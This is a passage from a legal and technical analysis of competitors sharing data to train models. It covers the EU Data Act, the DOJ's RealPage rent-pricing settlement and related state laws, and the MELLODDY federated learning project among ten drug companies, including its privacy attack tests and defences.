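Who gains from the data matters less under the Data Act. The test in Article 4(13) is whether the use could undermine the user's position in its market, and the test in Article 13 is whether it significantly harms the client's interests. Both can therefore apply when a vendor's use of the data helps a client's rival. But Article 4 covers only connected products, and Article 13 applies only after a failed attempt to negotiate and leaves the vendor several defences.

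The wholesalers' position under each rule is as follows:

| Situation | Data Act, Article 4 | Data Act, Article 13 | DMA, Article 6(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecasting vendor uses A's orders to improve B's forecasts | No | Possibly | No |
| The forecasting vendor starts its own wholesale business and uses A's orders to win A's customers | No | Probably | No, unless the vendor is a gatekeeper |
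| The maker of A's connected cold store uses its readings to help B | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Amazon uses A's marketplace sales to choose its own products | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Amazon uses A's marketplace sales to improve a tool for B | No | Possibly | Probably not |

"Possibly" and "probably" under Article 13 apply only if A tried to negotiate the clause. If A did not, and the vendor is neither a gatekeeper nor the maker of a connected product, neither law protects A's orders. A then has to rely on its contract and on antitrust law, which limits what information competitors can exchange through a vendor.

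## RealPage: a court order on training with competitors' data

In August 2024 the US Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against RealPage, a Texas company that pooled confidential data from its clients. Its software recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete for the same tenants. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. The order limits the data RealPage's software may use to calculate a rent more strictly than the data RealPage may use to train the models inside that software.

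### How the software used landlords' data

RealPage's software helps landlords decide what to charge for empty flats and what to offer tenants whose leases are about to end. It recommends a rent for each floor plan, meaning a group of similar flats in one building, and a price for each flat. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, take data directly from landlords' lease and accounting software. Landlords type the data into the third, Lease Rent Options.

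According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, RealPage collects data from its clients every night. Some of it is public, such as advertised rents. The rest includes the rent tenants pay after discounts, lease end dates, and the number of people who have visited a building or applied for a flat.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, RealPage used this data both in training and at runtime. In training, it used many landlords' records to build three models for AI Revenue Management:

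- AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a particular building.
- AI Supply I predicts how likely a tenant is to renew a lease before the landlord has approved a renewal offer.
- AI Supply II makes the same prediction after the landlord has approved an offer, so it takes the offered rent into account.

At runtime, the software applied these models to one building and added competitors' latest data. Competitors' rents also determined a price floor and a price ceiling for each floor plan. The Department alleged that RealPage let its recommendations rise above the ceiling but not fall below the floor.

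Suppose landlords A and B owned similar buildings in Charlotte, North Carolina, and both used RealPage. RealPage would have learned from B's past leases, as the forecasting vendor learned from the wholesalers' orders. It would also have used B's current figures each time it priced A's flats, as if the vendor had looked at one wholesaler's current orders to write the other's forecast. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported.

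### An agreement that caused the harm

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 bans monopolising a market. The Department brought two claims under Section 1. The first was that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share and use competitively sensitive information. The second was that the landlords had aligned the way they set rents by agreeing to use the software as RealPage designed it. Each landlord signed only its own licence, but the Department argued that the licences together harmed competition.

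The claim under Section 2 concerned rival software companies. According to the Department, RealPage had gathered so much confidential data that these rivals could not compete unless they signed similar agreements with landlords, so a company with a lawful product would lose to one with an unlawful product.

Slack and Atlassian can defend training on client data by pointing to the client's agreement, but in RealPage's case the Justice Department objected to the agreement itself. Landlord B let RealPage use its rents to price landlord A's flats and benefited from A's rents in return, and both could gain if rents went up. The tenants, who stood to lose, were not party to the contract, so a clearer clause or an opt-in setting would have made no difference to them.

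The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), on its later settlement with the property manager Pinnacle, states that landlords who cannot see each other's confidential data are more likely to act independently and compete harder on price. RealPage denies wrongdoing, as National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reported, and its settlement contains no admission.

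### What RealPage may use at runtime

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines competitively sensitive information as facts about a property that someone could reasonably use, alone or combined with other properties' data, to work out rental supply, demand or prices. The definition also covers a landlord's settings in the software. The limits on non-public data do not apply to an asking rent that B would quote to anyone looking for a flat, because that rent is public.

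RealPage had 180 days from an interim court order to stop using other owners' non-public data at runtime. It may use the owner's own data and public data. There are two exceptions.

A new building has too little history to show how its tenants respond to prices. RealPage may use records from another owner's building until the new one has two years of its own data, but only if the new building's owner has no comparable building. The records must come from outside the local area, meaning the city or town and the surrounding counties whose residents commute there. RealPage may not use the same records for two competing owners in one area, or reveal where the records came from.

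This exception sets no minimum age for the borrowed records, so the software could use B's current rents in Charlotte for a new building in Denver. That would do B little harm in most cases, but it might hurt B if the Denver owner also had flats in Charlotte and could recognise the figures.

The other exception covers surveys in which RealPage phoned or emailed landlords to ask about rents and occupancy. RealPage may still use answers it collected up to 30 September 2024, because the Department wanted to avoid disrupting some features it considered harmless. It may not run new surveys to set rents, so these answers become less useful as they age.

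Landlords can also put a rival's data into the software themselves. If A's manager learns what B's tenants really pay and types it in, RealPage may use the figure to recommend A's rents but may not train on it or pass it on to other landlords.

### What RealPage may use in training

RealPage may train on other owners' non-public data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in effect. The Department chose these limits because 12 months is the most common lease length in the United States and only about 7 per cent of leases are longer. By the time RealPage can use a record, the tenant has usually signed a new lease or left. *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, also links the 12-month limit to the norm of one-year leases.

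A lease normally counts as active or inactive based on the end date the landlord entered. RealPage can avoid checking each date by training on a copy of its database that is at least 16 months old when it puts the model into use, because every lease in that copy then counts as inactive. Some of those leases may still be running. For example, a two-year lease signed in January 2026 would count as inactive in a model that RealPage introduced in May 2027, eight months before the lease ended.

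Under a further limit, RealPage may use other owners' rents only to train AI Supply II, and not, for example, to calculate a market rent or rank a building against its rivals. The order allows this use because a model can't predict whether a tenant will accept an offer without the amount offered. Renewal offers are private, so RealPage could not replace them with public data.

The judgment also limits how finely a model may distinguish between places. AI Demand and the two AI Supply models may learn that tenants in North Carolina behave differently from tenants in Ohio, but not that tenants in Charlotte behave differently from tenants in Raleigh. Any other model trained on rivals' non-public data must not distinguish between places within the country.

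The Department allows state-level effects because states tend to be larger than the largest local rental markets in its complaint. This is generally true, but there are exceptions. The judgment counts the District of Columbia as a state, although its metropolitan area extends into Maryland and Virginia. All of Rhode Island is in the Providence metropolitan area. In both places, a state-level effect covers no more area than a local one.

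Finally, RealPage had to retrain, within 180 days, any model still in use that had been trained on forbidden data. Atlassian sets no deadline for the retraining it promises.

### Disclosure and the monitor

RealPage may not show one landlord another's non-public data in its pricing software "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", except for the old survey data. The ban therefore covers a ten-year-old average over fifty buildings as well as the rent of one flat. Atlassian justifies using clients' data across its products by de-identifying and aggregating it, but neither step would permit RealPage to show a landlord its rivals' figures.

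This ban covers only software that generates or recommends rents. The American Antitrust Institute notes that RealPage can still collect non-public data from users of its benchmarking products, which let landlords compare their buildings with others. RealPage employees may not use rivals' data when advising landlords on prices, and the company may not lead discussions of pricing strategy at its meetings for landlords.

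Other clauses deal with the claim that the software aligned rents:

- Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the price floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it hard to reject one.
- A feature that accepts recommendations automatically must use limits that each landlord has set.

The government may choose a monitor, whom the court appoints and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and can read RealPage's code, interview its staff, and get documents showing how it trains its models and which non-public data it uses. The monitor sends the government a report every year, but the government generally may not publish it, so landlords and tenants will rarely learn what the monitor found.

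The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. If the government decides within five years that the judgment has not repaired the damage to competition, it can ask the court for further remedies. A vendor's clients have far less power over its training. Slack's clients, for example, have to rely on the company's own account of what goes into its models.

### What happens when B cuts its rents

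Suppose B cuts the rent on its two-bedroom flats from $1,800 to $1,650 in March 2026 but doesn't advertise the cut. On 10 March, one of B's tenants accepts a renewal at the new rent for the year from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. For simplicity, assume RealPage had already made all the changes the judgment requires.

Before the changes, B's records would have reached RealPage that night, and the software could have used the new rent to price A's flats on 11 March. A's recommended rent might have fallen as a result. But B cut its rents to keep its tenants and win some of A's, and if A can respond the next morning, B gains little from the cut and has less reason to make one.

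After the changes, the software has to price A's flats without using B's discount. B's rent can influence A's price only through training, and only much later. The renewal is 12 months old on 10 March 2027, but the lease is still active for another three weeks, so RealPage may train on the renewal from 1 April 2027. If RealPage uses a database snapshot from 31 March 2026, it can put the resulting model into use from 31 July 2027.

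| Data from B | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unadvertised rents, at runtime | From 11 March 2026 | Not for A's flats |
| The same rents, in training | The next time RealPage trained its models | From 1 April 2027, only in AI Supply II |
| Whether tenants renewed, without the rent, in training | The next time RealPage trained its models | From 1 April 2027, in any of the three models |
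| Advertised rents | At once | At once |

Suppose A offers one of its tenants a renewal at $1,750 in August 2027. AI Supply II estimates how likely the tenant is to accept, and the software uses the estimate to predict how many of A's flats will become empty. That prediction affects the rent the software recommends for A's other flats. Suppose also that B supplied 40 of the 20,000 North Carolina renewals in the training data, or 0.2 per cent. The model may learn that tenants in the state are more likely to stay when the rent is lower, but it can't learn that B's rents were low in Charlotte in 2026.

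If B had instead put the $1,650 on its website, the rent would be public, and RealPage could use it for A's flats the same day, as it could before. The judgment protects only discounts that B does not make public.

### Why training gets lighter treatment

A model uses what it learned in training every time it runs, so banning B's rents at runtime does not end their influence on A's price. The Department wrote that its terms followed the principle that firms should not base prices on insight from competitors' confidential data. Read strictly, that principle would rule out training AI Supply II on B's renewals.

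The Department says the age limits keep out current and forward-looking data, which minimises the concerns about training. It also expects little harm from state-level effects, and notes that each model supplies only one of several inputs to the calculation. *Practical Takeaways From the DOJ's Algorithmic Pricing Settlement*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, concludes that the Department is more concerned about the use of data at runtime. In training, the Department seems willing to accept some confidential data, as long as RealPage leaves out current, price and local data, the most sensitive kinds.

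The age limit makes sense if the danger is that A will learn B's next move, because B's rent from a year ago is weak evidence of whether B is planning another cut. An age limit would also help the wholesalers. If their vendor trained only on orders and promotions at least a year old, wholesaler A's plan for this June would stay out of B's forecast, but the model could still learn that soft-drink sales double in the first hot week. B would get most of the improvement in its forecast, and much less of A's information would leak.

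A rent's age alone does little to protect it. Anyone who knew that B charged $1,650 in March 2026, and that local rents had since risen by 3 per cent, could guess that B now charged about $1,700. The judgment prevents this by also barring RealPage from showing B's old rent to A or using it to calculate a market rent. A vendor that copied only the 12-month rule would protect its clients much less.

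The Department's explanation is less convincing for AI Supply II, which is meant to learn how much rent tenants will accept before they move out. That limit changes slowly, so year-old data is nearly as good as new. Suppose A fears that raising the rent by $100 would drive out 10 of its 100 tenants, and the model predicts that only 2 would leave. A will probably raise the rent. Other landlords will get similar predictions and may do the same, though none of them has seen a rival's current price. A landlord would not need property inference to find out that limit, because the software already applies that knowledge to its prices.

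RealPage could reply that tenants' behaviour is not a rival's secret, and that landlords who understand it fill their buildings more efficiently. A large landlord can learn how tenants behave from its own buildings, but one with 50 flats needs the pooled data to estimate the most that tenants will pay. Whether it then undercuts its rivals or raises its rents depends on how much competition it faces.

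The Justice Department has been stricter with landlords. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for the property manager Willow Bridge bars the company from training its own pricing software on other companies' non-public data, however old. It also bars the company from pooling rents or occupancy figures from buildings it manages for different owners. Yet Willow Bridge may use any product that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment, including one with a model trained on its rivals' old leases.

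A complete ban is easier to check than a set of age, price and geography limits, and Willow Bridge doesn't need outside data as much as a software vendor does. These are sensible practical reasons for the difference, but they don't show that training on aged data is harmless. The Department also wrote that the right limits depend on the industry and the facts, so other vendors can't assume that 12 months will be enough.

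### What the critics found

The American Antitrust Institute sent the Department a detailed critique in February 2026. The Institute supports the settlement's aims but doubts that the terms will achieve them.

The runtime ban covers buildings whose owner is different from the owner of "a Subject Property", meaning a building that the software prices. RealPage might argue that every client's building is a Subject Property, so that only owners outside its client base count as different and it could keep using all its clients' data at runtime. The institute thinks this reading is less likely to be right, but notes that the Department struggled for years to enforce a 2010 settlement with Ticketmaster that it considered unambiguous.

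RealPage would have a poor case. The Department wrote in its explanation that recommendations must rest only on the owner's own confidential data and public data. The judgment also requires courts to interpret it in a way that restores competition. Still, the definition could easily have been clearer.

The institute is also concerned about data that landlords type in. In a town with a few large landlords, one could collect its rivals' plans and enter them, giving the software almost everything the runtime ban was meant to keep out. The institute accepts that such an exchange might break antitrust law, but doubts that the Department can police every local market. It also wrongly says that RealPage may train on this data, which the judgment expressly forbids.

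Its broadest objection is that RealPage can align rents without any confidential data. If the software recommends a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a city, each landlord knows that its rivals have probably had similar advice, so it can safely raise its own rents by 10 per cent. Rents go up even though most landlords have rejected the recommendation. The judgment protects landlords' right to reject recommendations, but that right would not help tenants much.

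Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, similarly told Common Dreams that the deal was a sham because landlords can also fix prices using public data. This is a fair criticism of the remedy, but it is a separate problem from what a model learns from a competitor's confidential data.

The limits should make RealPage's forecasts worse, and the institute suspects that RealPage accepted them because it can make up the loss by combining year-old private data with fresh public data, such as the monthly local figures that the property website Zillow publishes. Another explanation is that RealPage was changing its products anyway. It had begun to let clients leave non-public data out of the calculation in 2024, and it said the settlement would "bless the legality" of its changes.

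The Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on 8 May, reports that the Department received eight comments and still supported the judgment after considering them. The institute had also asked it to watch rents in the affected cities and reopen the case if they stayed too high. The government can do this under the five-year clause, but it would need to separate the software's effect on rents from other influences, such as new construction.

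### Approval and the remaining cases

The judge approved the settlement less than two weeks after the Department's response. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) describes the approval as "final" in its title but "preliminary" in its summary. "Final" is almost certainly right. Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported that the judge had signed off on the deal, and WSOC-TV described the document as a final judgment. Preliminary approval is a stage in class actions, but in a government antitrust settlement the court decides only once, after the public has commented.

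MLex's title also suggests that the states had settled with RealPage. But North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV in May that the state's own case was continuing. Nine states have settled with two of the landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each. Greystar manages more than 820,000 flats, according to Courthouse News. A judge approved the LivCor deal in June (MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026)).

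The Department has also settled with individual landlords, proposing judgments for Willow Bridge in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September. Pinnacle may not use another company's pricing software if the vendor trained it on other landlords' data, and the vendor must certify that its product complies.

The federal settlement with RealPage included no fine, but settlements in the tenants' own class action total roughly $360 million. US law lets people claim three times what they lost through an antitrust violation, and the RealPage judgment neither helps nor hinders such claims. For a vendor or client weighing the cost of pooling data, they may matter more than the government's order.

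### Hotels that used the same software without pooling data

Like landlords, competing hotels have shared pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed software from the same company, Cendyn, arguing that the licences had pushed up room rates. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case.

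The main difference from RealPage was that the guests did not allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential information or used one hotel's secrets to advise another. Each hotel remained free to set its own rates. The court held that competitors don't restrain trade merely by each buying the same software from the same vendor. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, so the court did not decide when parallel use of an algorithm might amount to a conspiracy.

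The decision weakens the argument that a common set of pricing rules is unlawful by itself. The American Antitrust Institute, which makes that argument about RealPage, had supported the guests' appeal. The decision does not bind the North Carolina court, which is in a different circuit. Its practical lesson for vendors is that a separate model for each client, trained only on that client's data, is much safer under antitrust law than a shared one.

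RealPage now falls between the two cases. At runtime, its software should use each client's own data and public data, much as Cendyn's allegedly did. In training, it still pools confidential records from competitors, and no court has ruled after a trial on whether that breaks the Sherman Act. The judgment allows this pooling because the government and RealPage agreed to it.

### New York and California

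Two states have passed laws that depend less on whether the data is secret. New York's law applies to rented homes and took effect in December 2025. It covers software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends rents or lease terms. Training an algorithm counts as processing, and the law covers historical as well as current prices. A landlord that uses such software to set rents can be treated as having agreed not to compete.

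Using aged data, as the federal judgment allows, may therefore not protect RealPage in New York. The New York law also makes no exception for public data, which partly answers Hepner's criticism. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech.

California's law, AB 325, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that uses competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The definition doesn't distinguish between secret and public data, or between training and runtime. But the law bans such an algorithm only when people use or distribute it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when they coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get past the first stage of a case,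 because they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

The wholesalers' forecasting service does not recommend prices, but it could still count as a common pricing algorithm in California. If wholesaler A's planned promotion lowers B's forecast for June, and B cuts its prices in response, A's data has influenced a price. The vendor would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion. After RealPage, a vendor should not assume that separate contracts with each client rule out an agreement.

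## MELLODDY: ten drug companies train one model by federated learning

Between June 2019 and May 2022, ten rival drug companies trained a model together in a project called MELLODDY. Each company kept its own records, unlike RealPage's clients, who sent theirs to a vendor that pooled them. MELLODDY is the best-documented attempt by direct competitors to share a model, because its members published the design, the attacks they tried on it and the results. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes newer networks that also use federated learning.

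The ten companies in MELLODDY were Amgen, Astellas, AstraZeneca, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, GSK, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Servier, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). They worked with five technology partners and two universities, with €18 million in funding from the EU and the drug industry. On the EU's page about the project, CORDIS's *Teaching machines to help with drug discovery*, the stated aim was to let the companies learn from their rivals' data while each kept its own chemical and biological research secret.

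### What the companies wanted to hide

Drug companies test candidate molecules in assays, laboratory tests that show, for example, whether a compound blocks a certain protein or poisons cells. A model that predicts the results helps chemists choose which compounds to make. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe the platform and report that the companies' combined data covered about 20 million compounds, over 40,000 assays and 100 million measurements, plus some 2 billion results from simpler screening tests. A table with a row for each compound and a column for each assay would have about 800 billion cells, and the model had to predict the more than 99 per cent that would be blank.

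The companies treat this data as a trade secret. They gathered it over decades, and patents do not yet protect most of it. Even a list of the compounds a company has tested could reveal which drugs it is planning. According to *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning*, this secrecy also prevented the project from identifying similar molecules across companies, although many methods of dividing data into training and test sets rely on that comparison.

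The data describes molecules, not people, so the companies had no one like the café owners to inform. They were agreeing only about their own business secrets.

Each company put its data into its own Amazon cloud account. It first turned every molecule into a "fingerprint", a list of 32,000 positions that shows which chemical fragments the molecule contains. It then removed the original structures and the assay names, so assays appeared on the platform only as column numbers. Like de-identification, this may be reversible. The project's risk analysis, *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (Pejo, Remeli and colleagues, 2022), assumed that a rival could turn a fingerprint back into a molecule, because other researchers had already done so with reasonable accuracy.

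### One round of training

In federated learning, the model travels and the data stays where it is. One round in MELLODDY went like this:

1. All ten companies start with identical copies of the shared weights.
2. Each company picks a random batch of its own compounds, compares the model's predictions with the measured results, and calculates an update. The update lists how far to move each weight, and in which direction, to reduce the errors.
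3. Each company sends its update to a central server, which the French AI company Owkin managed.
4. The server adds up the updates and sends back the total.
5. Each company applies the total to its copy, so all the copies are identical again.

A full pass through the data, called an epoch, took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours. A model typically needed about 20 epochs, so training one took about a day and a half to eleven days.

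The companies were together trying to make one number as small as possible:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₁₀L₁₀

Here L₁ is the model's error on the first company's data, L₂ its error on the second's, and so on. The weights w₁ to w₁₀ determine how much each company counts. Suppose there are only two companies, P with 3 million measurements and Q with 1 million, and the model's average error is 0.4 on P's data and 0.8 on Q's. If every measurement counts equally, P's weight is 0.75 and Q's is 0.25, so L is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

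Because L is a sum, the change that reduces it fastest is the sum of the changes that each company can calculate alone, so the server needs only those updates. But a large company's data can outweigh a small one's. For example, training would make a change that cuts P's error by 0.04 and raises Q's by 0.08, because it lowers L by 0.01. MELLODDY also tried weighting the companies more equally, but the shared model improved more when every measurement counted equally.

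### A shared trunk and private heads

The companies shared only the first part of the model, which they called the trunk. It turns a fingerprint into a shorter list of numbers that describes the molecule. The second part, the head, turns those numbers into predictions for particular assays. All ten companies trained the trunk together, but each trained its own head and never sent it anywhere. Each company's final model combined the shared trunk with its own head.

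The wholesalers could divide a forecasting model in the same way. The trunk would learn how weather, holidays and the type of shop affect orders, and A's head would turn this into forecasts for A's products.

The split suits drug research because rivals may study the same protein but rarely run the same assay. It also hides assay results better than sharing the whole model would. Pejó, Remeli and Ács explain in *Privacy @ MELLODDY*, a blog post for the project, that updates closer to the model's output contain more information about what a compound does, and those updates stayed within each company. The companies could also agree to share a head for standard safety tests that they all buy from outside laboratories, but only companies that contributed results would get it.

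But the trunk has to process the compounds themselves, so its updates contain traces of them. In the risk analysis, a trunk that turns 32,000 positions into 6,000 numbers has 192 million weights, and each company would send that many numbers to the server in every round.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose companies P, Q and R want to change one trunk weight by 3, −1 and 4, a total of 6. Before they send anything, each pair agrees on a secret random number: 50 for P and Q, 20 for P and R, and 70 for Q and R. One company in each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

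| Company | Real update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | +50 and +20 | 73 |
| Q | −1 | −50 and +70 | 19 |
| R | 4 | −20 and −70 | −86 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server gets 73, 19 and −86. It can add them to get 6, but it can't recover the 3, the −1 or the 4.

MELLODDY also hid the total from the server. Every company added the same extra secret number, which the server did not know. If that number is 100, the server receives 173, 119 and 14, which add up to 306. The companies then subtract 300 to get the real total, 6.

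If R's message never arrives, the server gets 73 + 19 = 92, which is meaningless because R's masks have not cancelled. Standard versions of the method can repair the total when somebody drops out. Oldenhof and colleagues removed the repair and required every company to stay connected, because subtracting a total without R from a total with R would reveal R's part.

The companies themselves learn the total, and each can subtract its own update from it. P can work out that Q and R together contributed 3, but not how much came from each. In a group of two, this subtraction would reveal the other company's update exactly, so secure aggregation could not protect wholesalers A and B from each other if they trained a model with no other companies. Among ten companies, nine would have to pool their updates to work out the tenth's.

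### Testing for a rival's compound

The project's privacy team, at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, tested attacks on its design. The team gave its highest severity rating to the risk that a rival would learn which compounds a company was testing. Pejo and colleagues ran the attacks on ChEMBL, a public database of compounds, split among ten simulated companies of very different sizes. They warn that the results might differ on the companies' real data.

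Their most successful attack used the fingerprints. A typical fingerprint has fewer than 70 of its 32,000 positions filled in. If no compound in a batch has a certain position filled in, the weights attached to that position do not change. An attacker can therefore test for a particular molecule by looking up its positions in the update. If most of the weights at every one of them have changed, somebody probably used that molecule in that round.

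The team tested the attack on 200 compounds, using 50 batches that included each compound and 50 that did not. The attack was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It detected the compound in every batch that included it, but also reported it in about a third of the batches that did not.

Another attack used the trunk's output. The attacker trains a similar trunk, learns how its output differs between compounds in its training data and other compounds, and looks for the same difference in the real trunk's output. The attack was right only 62 per cent of the time, and the attacker needs suitable data of its own.

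Both attacks reached these accuracies without access to any single company's update. Oldenhof and colleagues, citing the risk analysis, write that membership inference is over 90 per cent accurate on the update of one company. But the analysis reports 82 per cent for an update pooled from all participants, and gives no figure for a single company. It also estimates a 93 per cent chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds, calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.82) × (1 − 0.6). That formula treats accuracy as the chance of success, so two attacks that guessed at random, each with 50 per cent accuracy, would appear to have a 75 per cent chance of finding a compound.

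A single company's update should be easier to attack than a pooled one because it mixes fewer compounds, and Pejo and colleagues found that the attack weakened as the batches grew. Without masks, the server could therefore have checked whether any given molecule was in any company's data.

With masks, an attacker can still run the test on the total, but a positive result shows only that one of the companies used the compound. The team's blog post describes hiding which company it was as the main privacy objective in MELLODDY. The design did not guarantee that the compound's use by some company would stay hidden.

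### When one company leaves

Even that protection fails if the group's membership changes. Suppose P suspects that one of its rivals is working on a certain molecule. It tests the total for the molecule in every round and keeps finding it. If R then leaves the project and P stops finding the molecule, P can conclude that R had it. The same reasoning works in reverse when a company joins.

Pejo and colleagues simulated this with ten participants. They trained for 30 epochs with all ten, removed a participant that held the target compound, and trained for another 30. The attack found the compound in 26 of the first 30 epochs and in none of the last 30. If the departure had made no difference, the chance of such a split would be about 4 in 10 trillion. Secure aggregation worked throughout, but it did not prevent the attack because it protects each round separately and the attack compares rounds.

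Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract term that allows companies to join or leave only in groups. If P, Q and R left together, the others would learn that one of the three had the molecule, but not which. Software cannot enforce this, because a company can always switch off its computers, but a contract can at least oblige it to wait for others before leaving.

Leaving in groups gives weaker protection than one would expect from the number of companies. If Q and R are known to work only on cancer and the molecule is a heart drug, it almost certainly belongs to P. A company can also drop out unintentionally, for example when its server fails or an attacker knocks the server offline.

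MELLODDY could keep its membership fixed because it had ten members and trained once a year. The wholesalers' vendor would find this much harder, because its clients come and go every month and few small firms would accept a subscription they could cancel only together with two competitors.

### Noise and other defences

Differential privacy would limit what anyone could learn about a compound, no matter who was in the group. In training, it usually works by adding random noise to the updates, and a smaller ε means a stronger limit. Pejo and colleagues tested it on their whole public data set, held in one place, with protection for individual compounds. The model became useless when they added enough noise to bring ε down to 7.3, and with little enough noise to keep it useful, ε was 184,365, which gives practically no protection.

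Protecting a whole company with differential privacy would take still more noise, although it was the only defence the team knew of with a mathematical proof against the subtraction attack. The project rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much.

The test had 295,750 compounds, about a seventieth of MELLODDY's pool, and noise generally does less damage when there is more data. In the real runs, the companies might have been able to add enough noise to protect single compounds without harming the model too much. The larger pool would not have helped much with protecting whole companies, because there were only ten of them.

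The team also tried less demanding measures that come without a guarantee. The best one set every very small change in an update to zero, since a change that comes from a single compound tends to be small. The attack on the updates fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the attack on the trunk fell to 54 per cent. The model also became slightly more accurate.

The platform instead had all the companies send updates for the same random selection of weights in each round, which reduced the overhead of the masks. In the team's test on public data, this also defeated the attack on the updates as long as the companies sent no more than 60 per cent of the values. But the attack on the trunk remained about 60 per cent accurate, and the model's accuracy dropped from 71 to about 55 per cent. The real shared models did better than the companies' own models, so the loss in that small test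 evidently did not carry over in full.

### Who approved the training

The risk analysis assumes that every participant is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol and does no more than study what it receives. Oldenhof and colleagues justify this by pointing out that auditors had checked the code, and that a company that corrupted its training data would harm its own model most.

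That is a good argument against sabotage, but it doesn't rule out free riding. A company could keep its best compounds out of the pool and still receive the trunk. Secure aggregation would hide this, because nobody can see what each company sends. The analysis does not cover free riding. The assumption may be safe enough for ten large companies with reputations to lose, but it would be much riskier for a vendor with thousands of unknown clients.

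Before each yearly run, the German security firm cirosec spent two weeks reviewing the platform's design and code and trying to break in. In *IT security of the MELLODDY platform*, Dieckmann and Göller of Bayer explain that the engineers then had two weeks to fix the faults and cirosec had another week to retest. The drug companies made the final decision on whether to fix each fault. After the audit, at least three of the companies had to review every further change to the code.

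Each company's business leaders then consulted their security staff and decided whether to take part. A run could start only if at least six of the ten companies voted in favour. All ten security teams agreed to the first two runs. According to Johnson & Johnson, which owns Janssen, the platform also logged all activity, and members could ask for the log after a run.

Consent meant much more in MELLODDY than at Slack or Atlassian, where one administrator could consent for a whole company by leaving a setting unchanged. MELLODDY's companies knew who the other participants were and what the model was for, could inspect the code, and had to renew their consent every year. A vendor could copy some of this with little effort, for example by naming the purpose of each training run and asking clients before it starts.

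### What the companies gained

To measure the benefit, each company trained a model on its own data alone and compared it with the shared one. Both models trained on four fifths of the data, and the company tested them on the remaining fifth. The final models trained on all the data, which left none for this test, but they should be at least as good.

All ten companies did better with the shared model. Oldenhof and colleagues report that it was typically 4 per cent better at sorting compounds into active and inactive, and 2 per cent better at estimating the strength of an effect. The range of molecules for which it could make confident predictions grew by about 10 per cent.

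These percentages are shares of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review that calls the gains modest, puts the companies' own models at 0.6 to 0.8 for sorting compounds and 0.3 to 0.4 for estimating strength, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A sorting model that scores 0.70 is 0.30 short of perfect, so closing 4 per cent of that gap raises its score by 0.012, to 0.712. Closing 2 per cent of the gap for a strength model that scores 0.35 raises its score to 0.363.

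The wider range of confident predictions may be worth more. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* explains the measure, which is roughly the share of molecules for which the model can give a definite answer at a chosen level of confidence. In an interim test, the typical company gained 5.5 per cent, and the largest gain was 9.7 per cent. For the final result, the review gives 12 per cent, and Oldenhof and colleagues give 10. The measure is reliable only if the new molecules resemble the ones used to calibrate it, and drug chemists often look for molecules that don't.

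*Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a chemist who took part in some of the project's earliest discussions, points out that 5.5 per cent of a million molecules is 55,000. The post adds that most of the new confident predictions were about inactive compounds. Such predictions still save laboratory work, though they do not identify a drug.

The main scientific paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), by Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, found that more data kept improving the models, but by less and less. The gains were clearly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. This is probably because every drug company has to answer those questions about every candidate, so rivals' results are more relevant to them than to tests on a protein that one company focuses on.

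Computing for the third year cost $1.189 million, or about $119,000 per company. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's last report to the EU, gives the industry's average spending on each successful drug as €1.9 billion, so even a small improvement in choosing compounds could pay for the computing. The companies said they had seen benefits and planned to use the models, but the project ended too early to show whether the models led to a drug.

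### Attacks on finished models

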